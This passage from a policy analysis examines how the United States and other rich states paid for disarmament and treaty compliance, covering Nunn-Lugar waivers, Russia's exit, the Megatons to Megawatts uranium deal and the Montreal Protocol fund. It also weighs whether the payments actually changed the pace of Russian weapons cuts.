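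Bush's waiver released more than $300 million (Boyd 2002, *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*). But it expired with the fiscal year on September 30, so officials had less than eight weeks to commit the money.

| Period | New CTR spending in Russia |
|---|---|
| January 20 to August 7, 2002 | Blocked for 199 days |
| August 7 to September 30, 2002 | Allowed under a temporary waiver |
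| October 1, 2002 to January 2003 | No new money; existing work continues on funds left from 2002 |
| From January 2003 | Allowed under further waivers |

The first gap legally lasted six and a half months, but it may have been shorter in practice, because Harahan dates the end of new contracts to April.

### Waivers a year at a time

The Senate wanted to give the president permanent power to waive the conditions, but the House wanted a time limit. They settled on three years (Kucia, 2002, *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*). The president still had to justify and sign a new waiver each year before releasing that year's money. Congress made the power permanent starting in fiscal year 2006 and soon afterward repealed the conditions.

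The chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye had a separate and stricter set of conditions. After banning money for it in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, Congress allowed $50 million for 2002 if the Secretary of Defense could certify six things:

- Russia had given full and accurate information about its chemical stockpile.
- It was spending at least $25 million a year of its own on destruction.
- It had a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents.
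- It had passed a law to destroy all of them at one site.
- It had agreed to destroy or convert two former production plants.
- Other countries were committed to paying for the infrastructure that the plant needed.

The Bush administration could not certify that the conditions had been met. Congress allowed a waiver for fiscal year 2003 only, then renewed it for another year and kept extending it until 2011. When Bush signed the first waivers in January 2003, the conditions had held up funds for more than three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Releases Money to Destroy Russian Arms*.

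Construction began that March, and the plant opened six years later. By September 2011 Russia had destroyed more than 2,365 metric tons of nerve agent there, about 43 percent of the amount planned for the site. Russia did this even though the United States had never been satisfied with Russia's declaration.

### The arguments over conditions

In April 2002, Senator Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that it made no sense to help Russia meet its obligations if Moscow was using the money it saved on illicit weapons. Other members of Congress thought Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran and its military modernization were greater threats than the old missiles, and wanted the president to have only a narrow power to waive the conditions.

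The Bush administration wanted both the conditions and the waivers. It could withhold certification to show Russia that it expected better conduct, then sign a waiver so that it could still pay to destroy the weapons. Russia would never be quite sure of the money, because the president could refuse to sign.

Lugar saw this uncertainty as the problem. He warned that if Congress had to approve a new waiver every year, Russian reductions under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed warheads, could stop for more than six months at a time. Representative John Spratt objected to the conditions on chemical weapons, saying of Russia's stocks that "the sooner they're destroyed, the better", whether or not Russia had declared everything.

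Spratt's argument is hard to rebut where the aid destroys something dangerous to the payer. An incomplete declaration is a reason to worry about undeclared weapons, but it does not make the declared ones safer to leave alone. Helms's argument still applies here, but its strength depends on how much Russia would have spent on destruction without American help. If Russia would have spent almost nothing, as at the shipyards in the mid-1990s, the aid freed very little money.

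The results also favor the critics of the conditions. Russia's foreign ministry said it was "seriously perplexed" by the freeze, denied any violation, and complained that Washington had offered no concrete facts. It also suggested that the United States wanted to distract attention from its own conduct on the chemical and biological treaties. Ten years later, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russia still had not provided a complete list of the sites and people involved in its biological weapons work. Supporters of the conditions could reply that Washington never tested them properly because it began asking for a waiver almost at once.

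A smaller dispute, over trains that carried Russian warheads from military bases to storage or dismantlement, turned out better. The Pentagon was paying for the trains and wanted more information about the shipments. The trains stopped in November 2004 and started again in May 2005, after the two governments resolved the issue. The Congressional Research Service does not give the terms, so it is unclear how much Russia conceded. Still, the condition concerned the work the Pentagon was paying for, and the ministry that wanted the trains could provide the information. In 2002, by contrast, the shipyards could not get new contracts because Russia's biological institutes withheld information, and the yards had no control over the institutes.

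### Why Russia left

Russia had disliked some of the umbrella agreement's terms for years. The liability terms caused the most trouble, and Russian negotiators eventually argued that American contractors should at least pay for damage caused by sabotage. In 2003 this dispute stopped new contracts in a separate Energy Department program for disposing of plutonium. The United States would not give way, partly because it feared setting a precedent for CTR.

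The two governments reached a compromise on the plutonium program in July 2005. In June 2006, days before the umbrella agreement expired, they extended it for seven more years. Existing projects kept the old liability protection, but on future projects American contractors could be liable for sabotage and some accidents.

Some senior Russian officials complained that American specialists were learning state secrets at military sites, and called this humiliating, while American officials complained that they had too little access to do the work. For example, the Pentagon had bought 123 kilometers of fencing for warhead storage sites, but the Russian defense ministry insisted on installing it without American help, then reportedly put up very little. Until 2003 the ministry would not let Americans inside the sites to plan better security.

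In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the agreement again. Von Twickel (2012), reporting for *The Moscow Times*, wrote that officials disliked being treated as recipients of aid. A deputy foreign minister said the agreement no longer suited Russia, whose "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger". The ministry said Russia had received about $5 billion in total.

After the program had ended, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general and arms control specialist, wrote in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015) that Russians were generally very satisfied with the help. He dismissed the complaints about humiliation, noting that START I had allowed each side to monitor the other's missile production and that Americans had apparently not felt humiliated by it. He also rejected the claim that Washington had used the program to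 disarm Russia, because Russia destroyed only missiles that were nearing the end of their extended service lives.

Dvorkin thought the Russian government itself caused much of the waste Russians complained about. In Ukraine, one deputy defense minister controlled everything from customs to the choice of contractors. In Russia, several ministries shared responsibility for the same project, each with its own rules and permits. Russian officials drafted a plan to put one body in charge of each project, but it failed because no ministry wanted to lose a source of money. This fits the heptyl case, where the agency that signed for the plant did not own the fuel.

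Dvorkin agrees with the deputy foreign minister about the decision to leave. He attributes it to "Russia's years of plenty", when Moscow was asserting a larger role in the world. Russia offered to continue as an equal partner in an arrangement where the two countries would use their experience to help others with nuclear security.

The Obama administration had tried to meet this concern by describing CTR as a partnership rather than assistance. Nunn also used the word when he responded to the Russian decision in NTI's *Nunn Statement on the Future of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, where he hoped that changes to the program would strengthen the partnership. But the umbrella agreement still had the basic terms the Americans had obtained in 1992, when Russia was desperate for help.

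National pride and better finances probably combined to make Russia refuse the terms. It had given in over them in 1999, when its shipyards needed the contracts, but by 2012 it had enough money to refuse. If a recipient accepts a payer's terms only out of need, the payer should expect to lose those terms when the need passes, even if the work is unfinished.

### The end of nuclear security work

In June 2013, a protocol to a 2003 multilateral agreement on nuclear cleanup in Russia replaced the umbrella agreement. The protocol allowed some work on securing nuclear material to continue, but the Pentagon stopped paying to eliminate missiles and chemical weapons, and Russia took over those costs.

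For a few months the equal partnership looked as if it might work. In September 2013 the US Energy Department signed an agreement that would let Russian scientists into the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories and American scientists into sensitive Russian sites. In April 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, the department barred Russian scientists from its laboratories and stopped American government scientists from attending meetings in Russia.

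Russia did not respond in kind until November, when it announced that it would boycott the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. It later said that it would not start any new nonproliferation projects on its territory "in the current environment". In December Congress removed all funding for nuclear security in Russia from its spending bill. The New Republic, which described these events shortly afterward, blamed both governments.

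Most of the money Congress cut was in the Energy Department's budget, not CTR's. It had paid for locks, alarms, training and repairs at sites holding material that could be used in bombs. The handover of this work to Russia was far from complete. A 2013 Pentagon report tracked eight measures of Russia's readiness to maintain the security systems alone, and on half of them Russia was less than 20 percent of the way to the goal.

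Security work is never finished, because equipment such as alarm systems needs continual maintenance. A destroyed silo stays destroyed even if the payments stop, so the breakdown of 2014 put more of the security work at risk than of the disarmament.

### CTR without Russia

CTR lost its largest recipient, but eliminating Russian missiles was by then a small part of its budget. For fiscal year 2013 the Obama administration requested $519.1 million for the program, of which $68.3 million, about 13 percent, was for eliminating strategic arms in Russia and Ukraine.

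The program had been expanding beyond the former Soviet Union for almost a decade, beginning in 2004, when Albania asked for help destroying its chemical weapons. In the foreword to Harahan's history, Nunn and Lugar credit CTR with similar work in Libya and say it was helping with Syria's chemical weapons.

The biggest change was a shift toward biological security. Most of the increase in the fiscal year 2011 budget went to this work and to a new program for securing nuclear material around the world. CTR has equipped laboratories in Georgia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Afghanistan to store dangerous microbes safely and detect outbreaks. This is still threat reduction, but it differs from paying to remove missiles from silos because no treaty sets a deadline for improving a laboratory's security, and the recipient keeps what the money buys.

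### Russian eliminations after the payments ended

CTR's missile work in Russia ended short of the program's targets for 2018, but Russia still had to comply with New START. From February 5, 2018, each side could have no more than 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The table shows the figures Russia declared under the treaty.

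| | Limit | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 521 | 527 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 865 | 779 |

Russia met all three limits without CTR money after 2013. It was already below two of them when the treaty came into force, while the United States was still paying. The third required a net cut of only 65 launchers and bombers. Russia probably eliminated more than that, because it was also bringing new missiles into service. The totals do not show how many eliminations the United States had helped pay for before it left.

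New START expired on February 5, 2026. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, said that for the first time in decades there would be no limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. Even if Moscow and Washington wanted to revive the old arrangement, Russia no longer has a limit on its missiles that American money could help it meet.

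## Three other ways rich states have paid: shared funding, purchase and a treaty fund

The United States alone paid for CTR, and it contracted for the work country by country. A quarrel between Washington and a recipient government could therefore stop most of the work in that country, as it did in Belarus. Rich states have also paid for disarmament and treaty compliance by splitting the bill among several governments, by buying the material they wanted gone, and by setting up a common fund under a treaty.

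### The G8 Global Partnership

By 2002 the United States had allocated about $7 billion to threat reduction in the former Soviet Union across all its agencies. The other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had contributed less than $1 billion, according to Butler's *G8 10 Plus 10 Over 10*. That June the G7 and Russia, meeting as the G8 in Kananaskis, Canada, launched the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. They agreed to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, and the White House (2002) announced that the United States intended to provide half.

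The American half of the Partnership's funding was mostly a promise to continue existing spending. The Bush administration had already requested about $1 billion for this work in fiscal year 2003, and the president indicated that he would keep spending at that level for ten years. Any additional money had to come from the other governments.

The Partnership had no common fund. Each government chose its own projects and signed its own agreements with Russia. President Putin promised all of them the access, tax exemptions and liability protection that the Americans already had.

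This let each payer choose work that suited it. Russia wanted help with its chemical weapons and with submarines that CTR was not allowed to dismantle, including attack submarines. Other governments had no such restriction, and Butler thought the Nordic countries might be interested because submarines rusting in the Arctic could pollute it. A European consortium led by Germany built a plant at Gorny to destroy blister agents, while the United States concentrated on the nerve agents at Shchuch'ye.

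By May 2005 governments had pledged $17.1 billion, or $19.1 billion including Russia's $2 billion, according to a list published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Britain had promised $750 million and Poland $100,000. Without the American and Russian shares, the pledges came to $7.1 billion, well short of $10 billion but more than seven times what the other G7 members had given in the previous decade.

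The amount they delivered is harder to establish. The Mulroney Institute, a Canadian research center, puts the total since 2002 at more than $25 billion, from over 30 members. That exceeds the original target, but it covers more than ten years and includes work outside the former Soviet Union.

The American share is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service describes budgets of about $1 billion a year, which would have fulfilled the pledge. But its total for all agencies up to 2012 is $13 billion, only about $6 billion more than Butler's figure for the first decade. The two sources may have counted different programs.

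American officials later proposed a second round of $20 billion for the decade after 2012. The G8 did not take it up at its 2007 summit in Heiligendamm, Germany, where leaders were occupied with other issues, according to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*.

### Tying American money to other countries' money

Some members of the House of Representatives thought Russia and the Europeans were paying too little for the plant at Shchuch'ye. In 2003 the administration requested $200 million for it. The House cut this to $171.5 million and proposed a matching rule under which the Pentagon could spend more than $71 million only if Russia and other countries contributed, and the American contribution could be no more than twice theirs.

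If the limit applied to the whole $171.5 million, the others would have had to provide about $86 million. House and Senate negotiators rejected the rule and approved the full $200 million. By December 2003 six other countries had contributed $69 million anyway, so another $17 million from Russia would have met the House's requirement. The rule might have done little harm, but under it any shortfall in other countries' payments could have delayed the destruction of nerve agent.

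The Pentagon eventually limited its costs in a different way, by having Russia cover overruns. The plant's estimated cost had risen from about $750 million to more than $1 billion, and a review found that finishing it under the existing contract could cost an extra $300 million. Russia had claimed it could finish the plant faster and more cheaply. GAO reports that in November 2007 Russia agreed to take over hiring subcontractors and to pay any costs above $1.0392 billion. The American contractor stayed on to check the quality of the work.

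Another idea was to forgive Soviet-era debt if Russia spent rubles on nonproliferation, as a supporter of threat reduction proposed in the Los Angeles Times (2001). The Bush administration had complained that Russia was leaving the United States to pay for things that should have been Russian priorities, and this swap would make Russia spend its own budget on them.

In September 2002 Bush signed a law that allowed the Treasury to restructure up to $300 million of the debt for this purpose. Russia would pay into a special account for agreed projects. Italy and France were reportedly interested in swaps, but Germany was said to have offered new money to avoid them. Some Russians worried that the swaps would cause inflation or damage the country's credit rating.

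A debt swap makes the recipient spend more on security only if it would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it was going to default, the creditor gives up very little and the recipient has to find money it may not have.

### Buying the uranium from Russian warheads

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over 20 years. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two Russians who reviewed the deal, write that the uranium was enough for 20,000 warheads. The program became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

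Weapons uranium is usually about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Russia diluted the weapons uranium to reactor grade, and its state company Tenex sold it to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which resold it to American power plants. The plan was to dilute 10 tons a year for the first five years and 30 tons a year for the next fifteen.

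The purchase could largely pay for itself because the power plants needed fuel anyway. CTR's managers had to ask Congress for money every year, but USEC could pay Russia from its sales. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* put the deal's value to Moscow at about $12 billion, or $600,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. The total is more than Congress authorized for CTR in its first 21 years.

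Russia also had a good reason to deliver. Unlike with the missile fuel meant for Krasnoyarsk, the United States was the customer.

### What the price disputes did

The natural uranium in reactor fuel and the work of enriching it are priced separately. Power companies often buy the uranium themselves and pay an enrichment company only to enrich it. USEC was an enrichment company, so it wanted the enrichment in the Russian fuel but had little use for more natural uranium.

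The contract therefore required USEC to pay promptly for the enrichment component, but for the natural uranium only when it was "used or sold". A participant in the deal told UxC, a company that follows the nuclear fuel market, that USEC was not going to use the uranium. American trade restrictions also limited its sale. As a result, Russia would have had to wait until 2013 for about a third of its money.

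This probably explains why other estimates of the deal's value are lower. The trade website uranium.info values the contract between the two companies at $8 billion, two-thirds of $12 billion.

In October 1994 the two companies also failed to agree on a price for the enrichment. Deliveries were due to start in June 1994 but did not begin until June 1995. That month Viktor Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that withholding a third of the payment was "robbery in broad daylight" and threatened to find other buyers. He had signed the original contract, according to a chronology by UxC.

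Congress passed a law in 1996 that returned ownership of the natural uranium to Russia and let it sell a gradually increasing amount in the United States. But the same law prepared USEC for privatization, and a private company had to make a profit for its shareholders even when paying Russia a higher price would have been good for American security.

In September 1998, weeks after the sale of USEC, President Yeltsin told President Clinton he would announce the end of the deal. The deal survived partly because three Western companies agreed in 1999 to buy much of the natural uranium.

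The enrichment price caused more trouble, and Bleek reported that shipments had to wait for the two companies to reach a tentative agreement. In June 2002 the two governments approved a contract that tied the price to the market. Scoblic reported in *United States, Russia Approve New "HEU Deal" Contract* that Russia had diluted about 150 tons by then. This was only 30 percent of the total after nine years, though the original schedule had left most of the work for later years.

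The deal ended in 2013, after Russia had diluted all 500 tons. It outlasted the disputes because both sides needed it. Russia needed the income, and Neff wrote in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that the Russian fuel had become essential to the roughly 100 American reactors, which generated more than 20 percent of the country's electricity.

### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries had done little of the damage and did not want to pay for replacing the chemicals, so in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover those countries' extra costs. Industrial countries pay into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations. More than 140 developing countries qualify under Article 5 of the treaty, which requires that they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the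 original controlled chemicals per person each year.

An executive committee with equal numbers of donor and recipient countries approves the spending. The fund pays what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory has to replace an ozone-damaging coolant, the incremental cost is roughly:

cost of converting the factory + extra running costs during the transition − savings from the new equipment

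The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes the cost of converting existing plants and buying patents. Countries are supposed to choose the most cost-effective option and consider other uses for a plant before abandoning it. The fund's committee also has to consider how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues". The fund helps a factory stay in business without the chemical, whereas CTR paid for cutting up a submarine but not for whatever the navy might use instead.

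The fund limits which factories qualify. It does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a company, for instance. The treaty's expert panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, deducted 15 percent from its manufacturing estimates to allow for this in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The fund also sets cut-off dates so that nobody can build a new plant just to be paid for converting it.

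However, the fund can pay to convert the same factory twice. Some companies replaced ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too, and these companies can now get money for a second conversion.

### Paying for production to stop

Large payments usually come in installments under an agreement with the recipient government. In 1999 the executive committee agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals behind the ozone hole. China had to keep its output below a limit that fell each year, and auditors working for the World Bank checked the plants before the committee released each new payment. China closed its last major CFC plants in 2007, before the 2010 deadline.

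The fund also holds back some of the money for certain projects until the end. In plans to phase out HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs, countries have to wait until the final year for 10 percent of the money for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners.

Auditing known plants does not rule out production elsewhere. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. Apparently, someone had illegally started making it again. A small chemical plant is much easier to hide than a missile silo, which is hard to rebuild without being seen by satellite. The parties are now planning pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695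 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that possible host countries are worried about legal liability and control of their data.

Even so, the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances under the treaty, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The fund is only partly responsible, since the treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it and chemical companies developed good substitutes. But the fund removed the objection that poor countries could not afford to comply.

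Donors decide every three years how much to provide. Before 2024 they provided an average of about $500 million each time, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). They raised this to a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, then agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years. Only $360 million of that is new, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

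The expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to *Rwanda*, an allAfrica news report on the negotiations. The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 percent of this. Slow spending may have made the cut easier. A year earlier, the *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, had criticized the fund for leaving so much of its budget unspent.

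### When destroying a gas paid better than selling the product

The Clean Development Mechanism, a separate scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, shows what can go wrong when a buyer pays for destruction without considering what it costs. It let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by buying credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Each credit represented a cut of one metric ton of carbon dioxide.

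Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. The scheme counted a ton of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one ton earned 11,700 credits. If making 100 tons of refrigerant produced three tons of HFC-23, and credits sold for €10 each, the arithmetic for each ton of refrigerant was:

0.03 tons of HFC-23 × 11,700 credits × €10 ≈ €3,500

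In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, Wara (2007) estimated that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He calculated that the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

The scheme's managers saw the danger, so they excluded new factories and capped the amount of gas for which each existing factory could earn credits. But Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives Under the CDM*, still found two plants that produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, then more once they could. The European Union banned the credits from its carbon market in 2013.

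The Multilateral Fund now pays for controlling HFC-23 on the basis of cost. A factory has much less to gain from creating waste if the fund covers only the cost of dealing with it. For 2027 to 2029, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel budgeted only $11.76 million for this and for planning cuts in HFC production, though the figure is not directly comparable with Wara's because there are fewer factories. Measurement is still a problem, because reported HFC-23 emissions do not match estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

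### How these designs compare with CTR

The Global Partnership spread the cost among several governments and paid for work that Congress would not let CTR do. A dispute with one donor did not have to stop projects funded by the others. But more donors meant more agreements to negotiate, and nobody could make a government honor its pledge, whereas CTR's managers knew each year how much Congress had given them.

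The uranium purchase gave Russia a reason to hand over something valuable, which CTR never did with the missile fuel. It also depended much less on Congress, but it exposed the dismantling program to fuel prices, trade restrictions and a private company's profits. The purchase could work only because diluted uranium had a civilian buyer and could not easily be turned back into weapons material, whereas equipment resold in working order could still be used as before by its new owner.

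The Multilateral Fund gave recipients a vote on how to spend the money and a common rule for what they could claim. This avoids much of the resentment Russia felt toward CTR, and one donor cannot cut off a country over an unrelated quarrel. But the rule requires someone to work out what each factory would have done without the treaty, and the factory's owner knows this better than anyone. Donors can also agree to the rule and then provide only half the money it requires.

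## What the payments changed: the cases compared

The table compares the main weapons cases. All of them were CTR projects except the uranium purchase.

| Case | Did the recipient want the cut? | Did the item have another use? | What released payment | Who could stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's missile silos | Yes, if others paid | No, though Russia bought some of the missiles | At first equipment orders, later work on each silo | Ukraine's government | All gone by the end of 2001 |
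| Kazakhstan's SS-18 silos | Yes | No | Contractors' work on the silos | Russia, until it had removed its missiles | All 104 destroyed |
| Russian submarines, 1994–1997 | Yes | Only as scrap | Delivery of equipment | The navy and the shipyards, by running out of money | None finished by October 1996 |
| Russian submarines, from 1998 | Yes | Only as scrap | Milestones that American officials had checked | The shipyards and both governments | One finished every six to nine months |
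| Russian SS-25 mobile launchers | Only once new missiles arrived | Yes, as working weapons | Work on launchers that Russia had retired | Russian commanders | 197 destroyed by 2013, 55 percent of the target |
| Heptyl plant at Krasnoyarsk | Yes for the missiles, but not for their fuel | Yes, in space rockets | Progress on the plant | Russia's Ministry of Defense | Never used |
| Solid-fuel plant at Perm, then Votkinsk | Yes in Moscow, but residents opposed the plant | No | Progress on design and construction | Local and regional governments | Never built |
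| Chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye | Yes | No | Progress on construction | Congress and the regional governor | Opened in 2009 |
| Launch pads in Belarus | Not urgently | Yes, if a rocket force returned | Contractor's work on the pads | Belarus's defense ministry and the US government | Work stopped in 1997 |
| Uranium from Russian warheads | Yes, for the income | Yes, as reactor fuel | Delivery of diluted uranium | The two trading companies | All 500 tons diluted by 2013 |

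### Why some cases worked

In December 1992 Nunn told reporters that for the first time in history there were "countries who want to get rid of nuclear weapons", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senators US Must Dismantle Weapons* (1992). Most of the cases support him, but willingness alone was not enough. Russia's navy wanted to scrap its old submarines as much in 1995 as in 1999, but in 1995 the shipyards were making almost no progress.

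The submarines are the best comparison because the yards, the owner and the work stayed the same while the terms of payment changed. Under the early agreements, the United States had met its obligations once the cranes arrived. After 1998, it owed a yard money only when the yard finished a stage of the work. The new contracts also paid much more, so some of the improvement may have come from the amount rather than the terms.

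For both abandoned plants, the Pentagon paid for progress on construction rather than for destruction. It paid for Shchuch'ye the same way, and that plant did destroy nerve agent. Nobody wanted to buy the agent, the depot that held it was close by, and the region needed the jobs. Paying for construction seems a reasonable risk when the recipient has no better use for the material and the plant benefits its neighbors.

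Where the item had another use, the recipient delayed giving it up or sold it. Russia kept its SS-25s until it had replacements, and its Ministry of Defense sold the heptyl. The uranium also had a valuable use, but the United States bought it.

In most of the failures, the people who could stop the work gained little or nothing from letting it continue. The Ministry of Defense would have lost its fuel sales, and Udmurt politicians would have lost votes. Belarus's defense ministry wanted help with its surplus tanks, not its launch pads. By contrast, the shipyard directors received wages for their workers, and Ukraine's rocket officers received homes. GAO reported in 1995 that Russian security concerns had delayed the silo work in Kazakhstan for several months. But Russia had little reason to object once its missiles were out.

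Ten cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several often failed together. In the heptyl case, for example, the fuel had another buyer, the Pentagon paid in advance, and the ministry that owned the fuel had promised nothing. I would still expect a payment to fail if the owner has a better offer, even when the other conditions are met, because that is the only condition that contract terms do not change.

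### Would Russia have made the cuts anyway?

Skeptics of arms control sometimes argue that treaties only record cuts already under way. A similar argument against CTR is that the United States paid for cuts that would have happened anyway, because Russia's missiles were old and its government was poor.

The timing supports this argument. The Pentagon told GAO in 1995 that CTR had contributed to eliminating about 630 strategic launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. But Russia had already eliminated more than 400 by July 1994, and the first American equipment for this work did not arrive until September. That leaves about 230 that CTR equipment could have helped eliminate. The number could be somewhat higher, because GAO's 1994 report counts eliminations over the previous four years, and some of those would have come before the collapse.

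Russia also had fairly little left to eliminate. In 1994 GAO estimated that it had to eliminate only about 200 more delivery vehicles under START I, if Ukraine and Kazakhstan eliminated theirs. By April 1995 Russia had eliminated enough launchers to meet its share of the treaty's limit on delivery vehicles, but it was still over the warhead limit.

Russia also did not eliminate launchers faster overall after the aid arrived. Before that, it eliminated more than 400 in four years, or about 100 a year. The CTR scorecard for May 2013 lists 1,187 missile launchers, of which 280 were silos in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The other 907 or so took almost 19 years, or just under 50 a year. But this comparison is unfair to the program because the scorecard leaves out launchers that Russia destroyed without help. The later work also included many submarines, and removing a submarine's launchers takes longer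 when its reactors still hold fuel.

These figures make it hard to believe that American money caused Russia to reduce its forces. But payments can make cuts happen sooner, or get retired weapons destroyed. The program's sponsors mostly claimed these smaller effects. In their 1992 report, Nunn and Lugar wrote that Russia wanted to reduce its weapons, but that all four states needed American help to do it "safely and promptly". The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* similarly describes the money as meant to "enable or accelerate" dismantlement.

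#### Making the cuts happen sooner

When GAO challenged the need for aid to Russia in 1994, the Pentagon replied that Russia could have met START I without help if the Soviet Union had stayed together, but the breakup had left equipment, materials and skilled people in other countries. Russian officials had shown the Pentagon a schedule in which American aid brought many eliminations forward to the next two or three years. GAO saw this schedule but not one for the same work without aid, so it could not tell how much time the aid would save. It accepted that aid could make the work more efficient, and dropped a suggestion that Congress delay the money.

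Russian officials also told GAO that moving and disposing of rocket fuel was their worst bottleneck and had forced them to stop dismantling SS-18s in Kazakhstan for three months. They were asking for more aid at the time, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But a three-month stoppage is a specific claim, and the tank containers the United States supplied directly addressed the bottleneck.

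The shipyards provide better evidence. Before the 1998 contracts, they planned to dismantle a submarine every 16 to 18 months, and afterward they finished one every six to nine months. Suppose these figures apply to each of the three yards. From the first contract in March 1998 to the START I deadline in December 2001 was 45 months, so using the middle of each range:

Old pace: 3 yards × 45 months ÷ 17 months ≈ 8 submarines

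New pace: 3 yards × 45 months ÷ 7.5 months = 18 submarines

The difference is 10 submarines, with about 150 launchers. This may understate the effect, since the old pace was only a plan and the yards had finished none of their submarines by October 1996. But Russia might have met the deadline another way. In January 1998 the former Soviet states were about 1,600 warheads over the limit, and each SS-18 carried ten, so retiring more SS-18s would have closed the gap too.

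START II gave Russia and the United States until 2003 to meet its lower limits, or until the end of 2000 if the United States helped finance Russia's dismantlement. The treaty never came into force, so nobody found out whether American money would have sped up the reductions.

The case for aid was stronger in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told GAO that they could not continue dismantling without American help. They too were asking for money, so they had a reason to overstate the need, but the United States planned to cover more than 70 percent of the estimated cost. Without that aid, Ukraine would have had to find the money while its economy was collapsing.

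#### Making the cuts permanent and visible

Dvorkin's point that Russia scrapped only missiles near the end of their extended service lives does not show that the money was wasted, though American critics could use it to argue so. Old missiles remain until someone dismantles them, and Russia had already kept these past their original retirement dates. In the late 1990s it even wrote down Ukrainian debt to acquire some SS-19s, which a government does not usually do for weapons it considers worthless.

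Poverty could also keep weapons in existence, because Russia could retire a submarine but lack the money to dismantle it. American money probably did not change whether such a submarine would go to sea again, but it paid for cutting out the launchers, which removed them from the START I count and made them impossible to reuse.

The money did less to help verify the cuts. CTR's managers got closer to the work, sometimes at sites Russia would not otherwise have let them enter, but most of the proof that Russia had destroyed its weapons came from START I inspections.

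#### What 2018 shows

When Russia ended the program, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that Russia could afford to continue alone, but asked whether it would. Russia met all three New START limits in February 2018 without CTR money. This is good evidence that Russia no longer needed the payments by 2013, but weak evidence about whether it needed them in the 1990s, when the government was much poorer.

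The test was also easy, because Russia had so little left to cut and could use plants that the United States had helped pay for. In 2015 Dvorkin wrote that the equipment for cutting up missiles at Surovatikha was apparently still working. The program had left a similar plant for mobile launchers and solid-fuel missiles at Pibanshur, in Udmurtia.

The last few years of payments probably changed the least. Between about 2010 and May 2013, the scorecard grew by 152 land-based missiles, 44 submarine missiles and one submarine, and Russia could probably have paid to eliminate all of these itself. There is a much stronger case that the submarine contracts signed around the time of the ruble collapse made a difference, because Russia's finance minister had already said there was no money for the work.

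### Did the money pay for new missiles?

Some of the senators who opposed the aid in 1991 had raised the problem of fungibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that Moscow would shift resources from protecting and dismantling its older weapons to developing and producing others that could threaten the United States. This could happen even if the aid paid for exactly what Congress intended.

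In 1996 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington, applied the argument to CTR. It wrote that the program had "eased the Russian military's budgetary woes" and freed money for the war in Chechnya and for modernizing Russia's forces. It wanted Congress to end the funding. It also thought the program had accomplished very little, and that this might be a good thing because there had been less opportunity to waste money or do harm.

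These two criticisms do not fit together well. Russia sent its army into Chechnya in December 1994, but by that June the Pentagon had paid out only $46.5 million for all CTR projects in Russia. According to GAO, this included about $14 million for making warhead railcars safer, $11.4 million for designing a storage site and $9.1 million for emergency equipment. Just $60,000 had gone toward eliminating delivery vehicles. The Pentagon's records lagged behind the work, and for a group of projects that GAO checked the following year, the true value of the work was almost double the recorded payments. But even twice $46.5 million would have covered little of the cost of a war, and Russia would probably not have bought some of these things itself.

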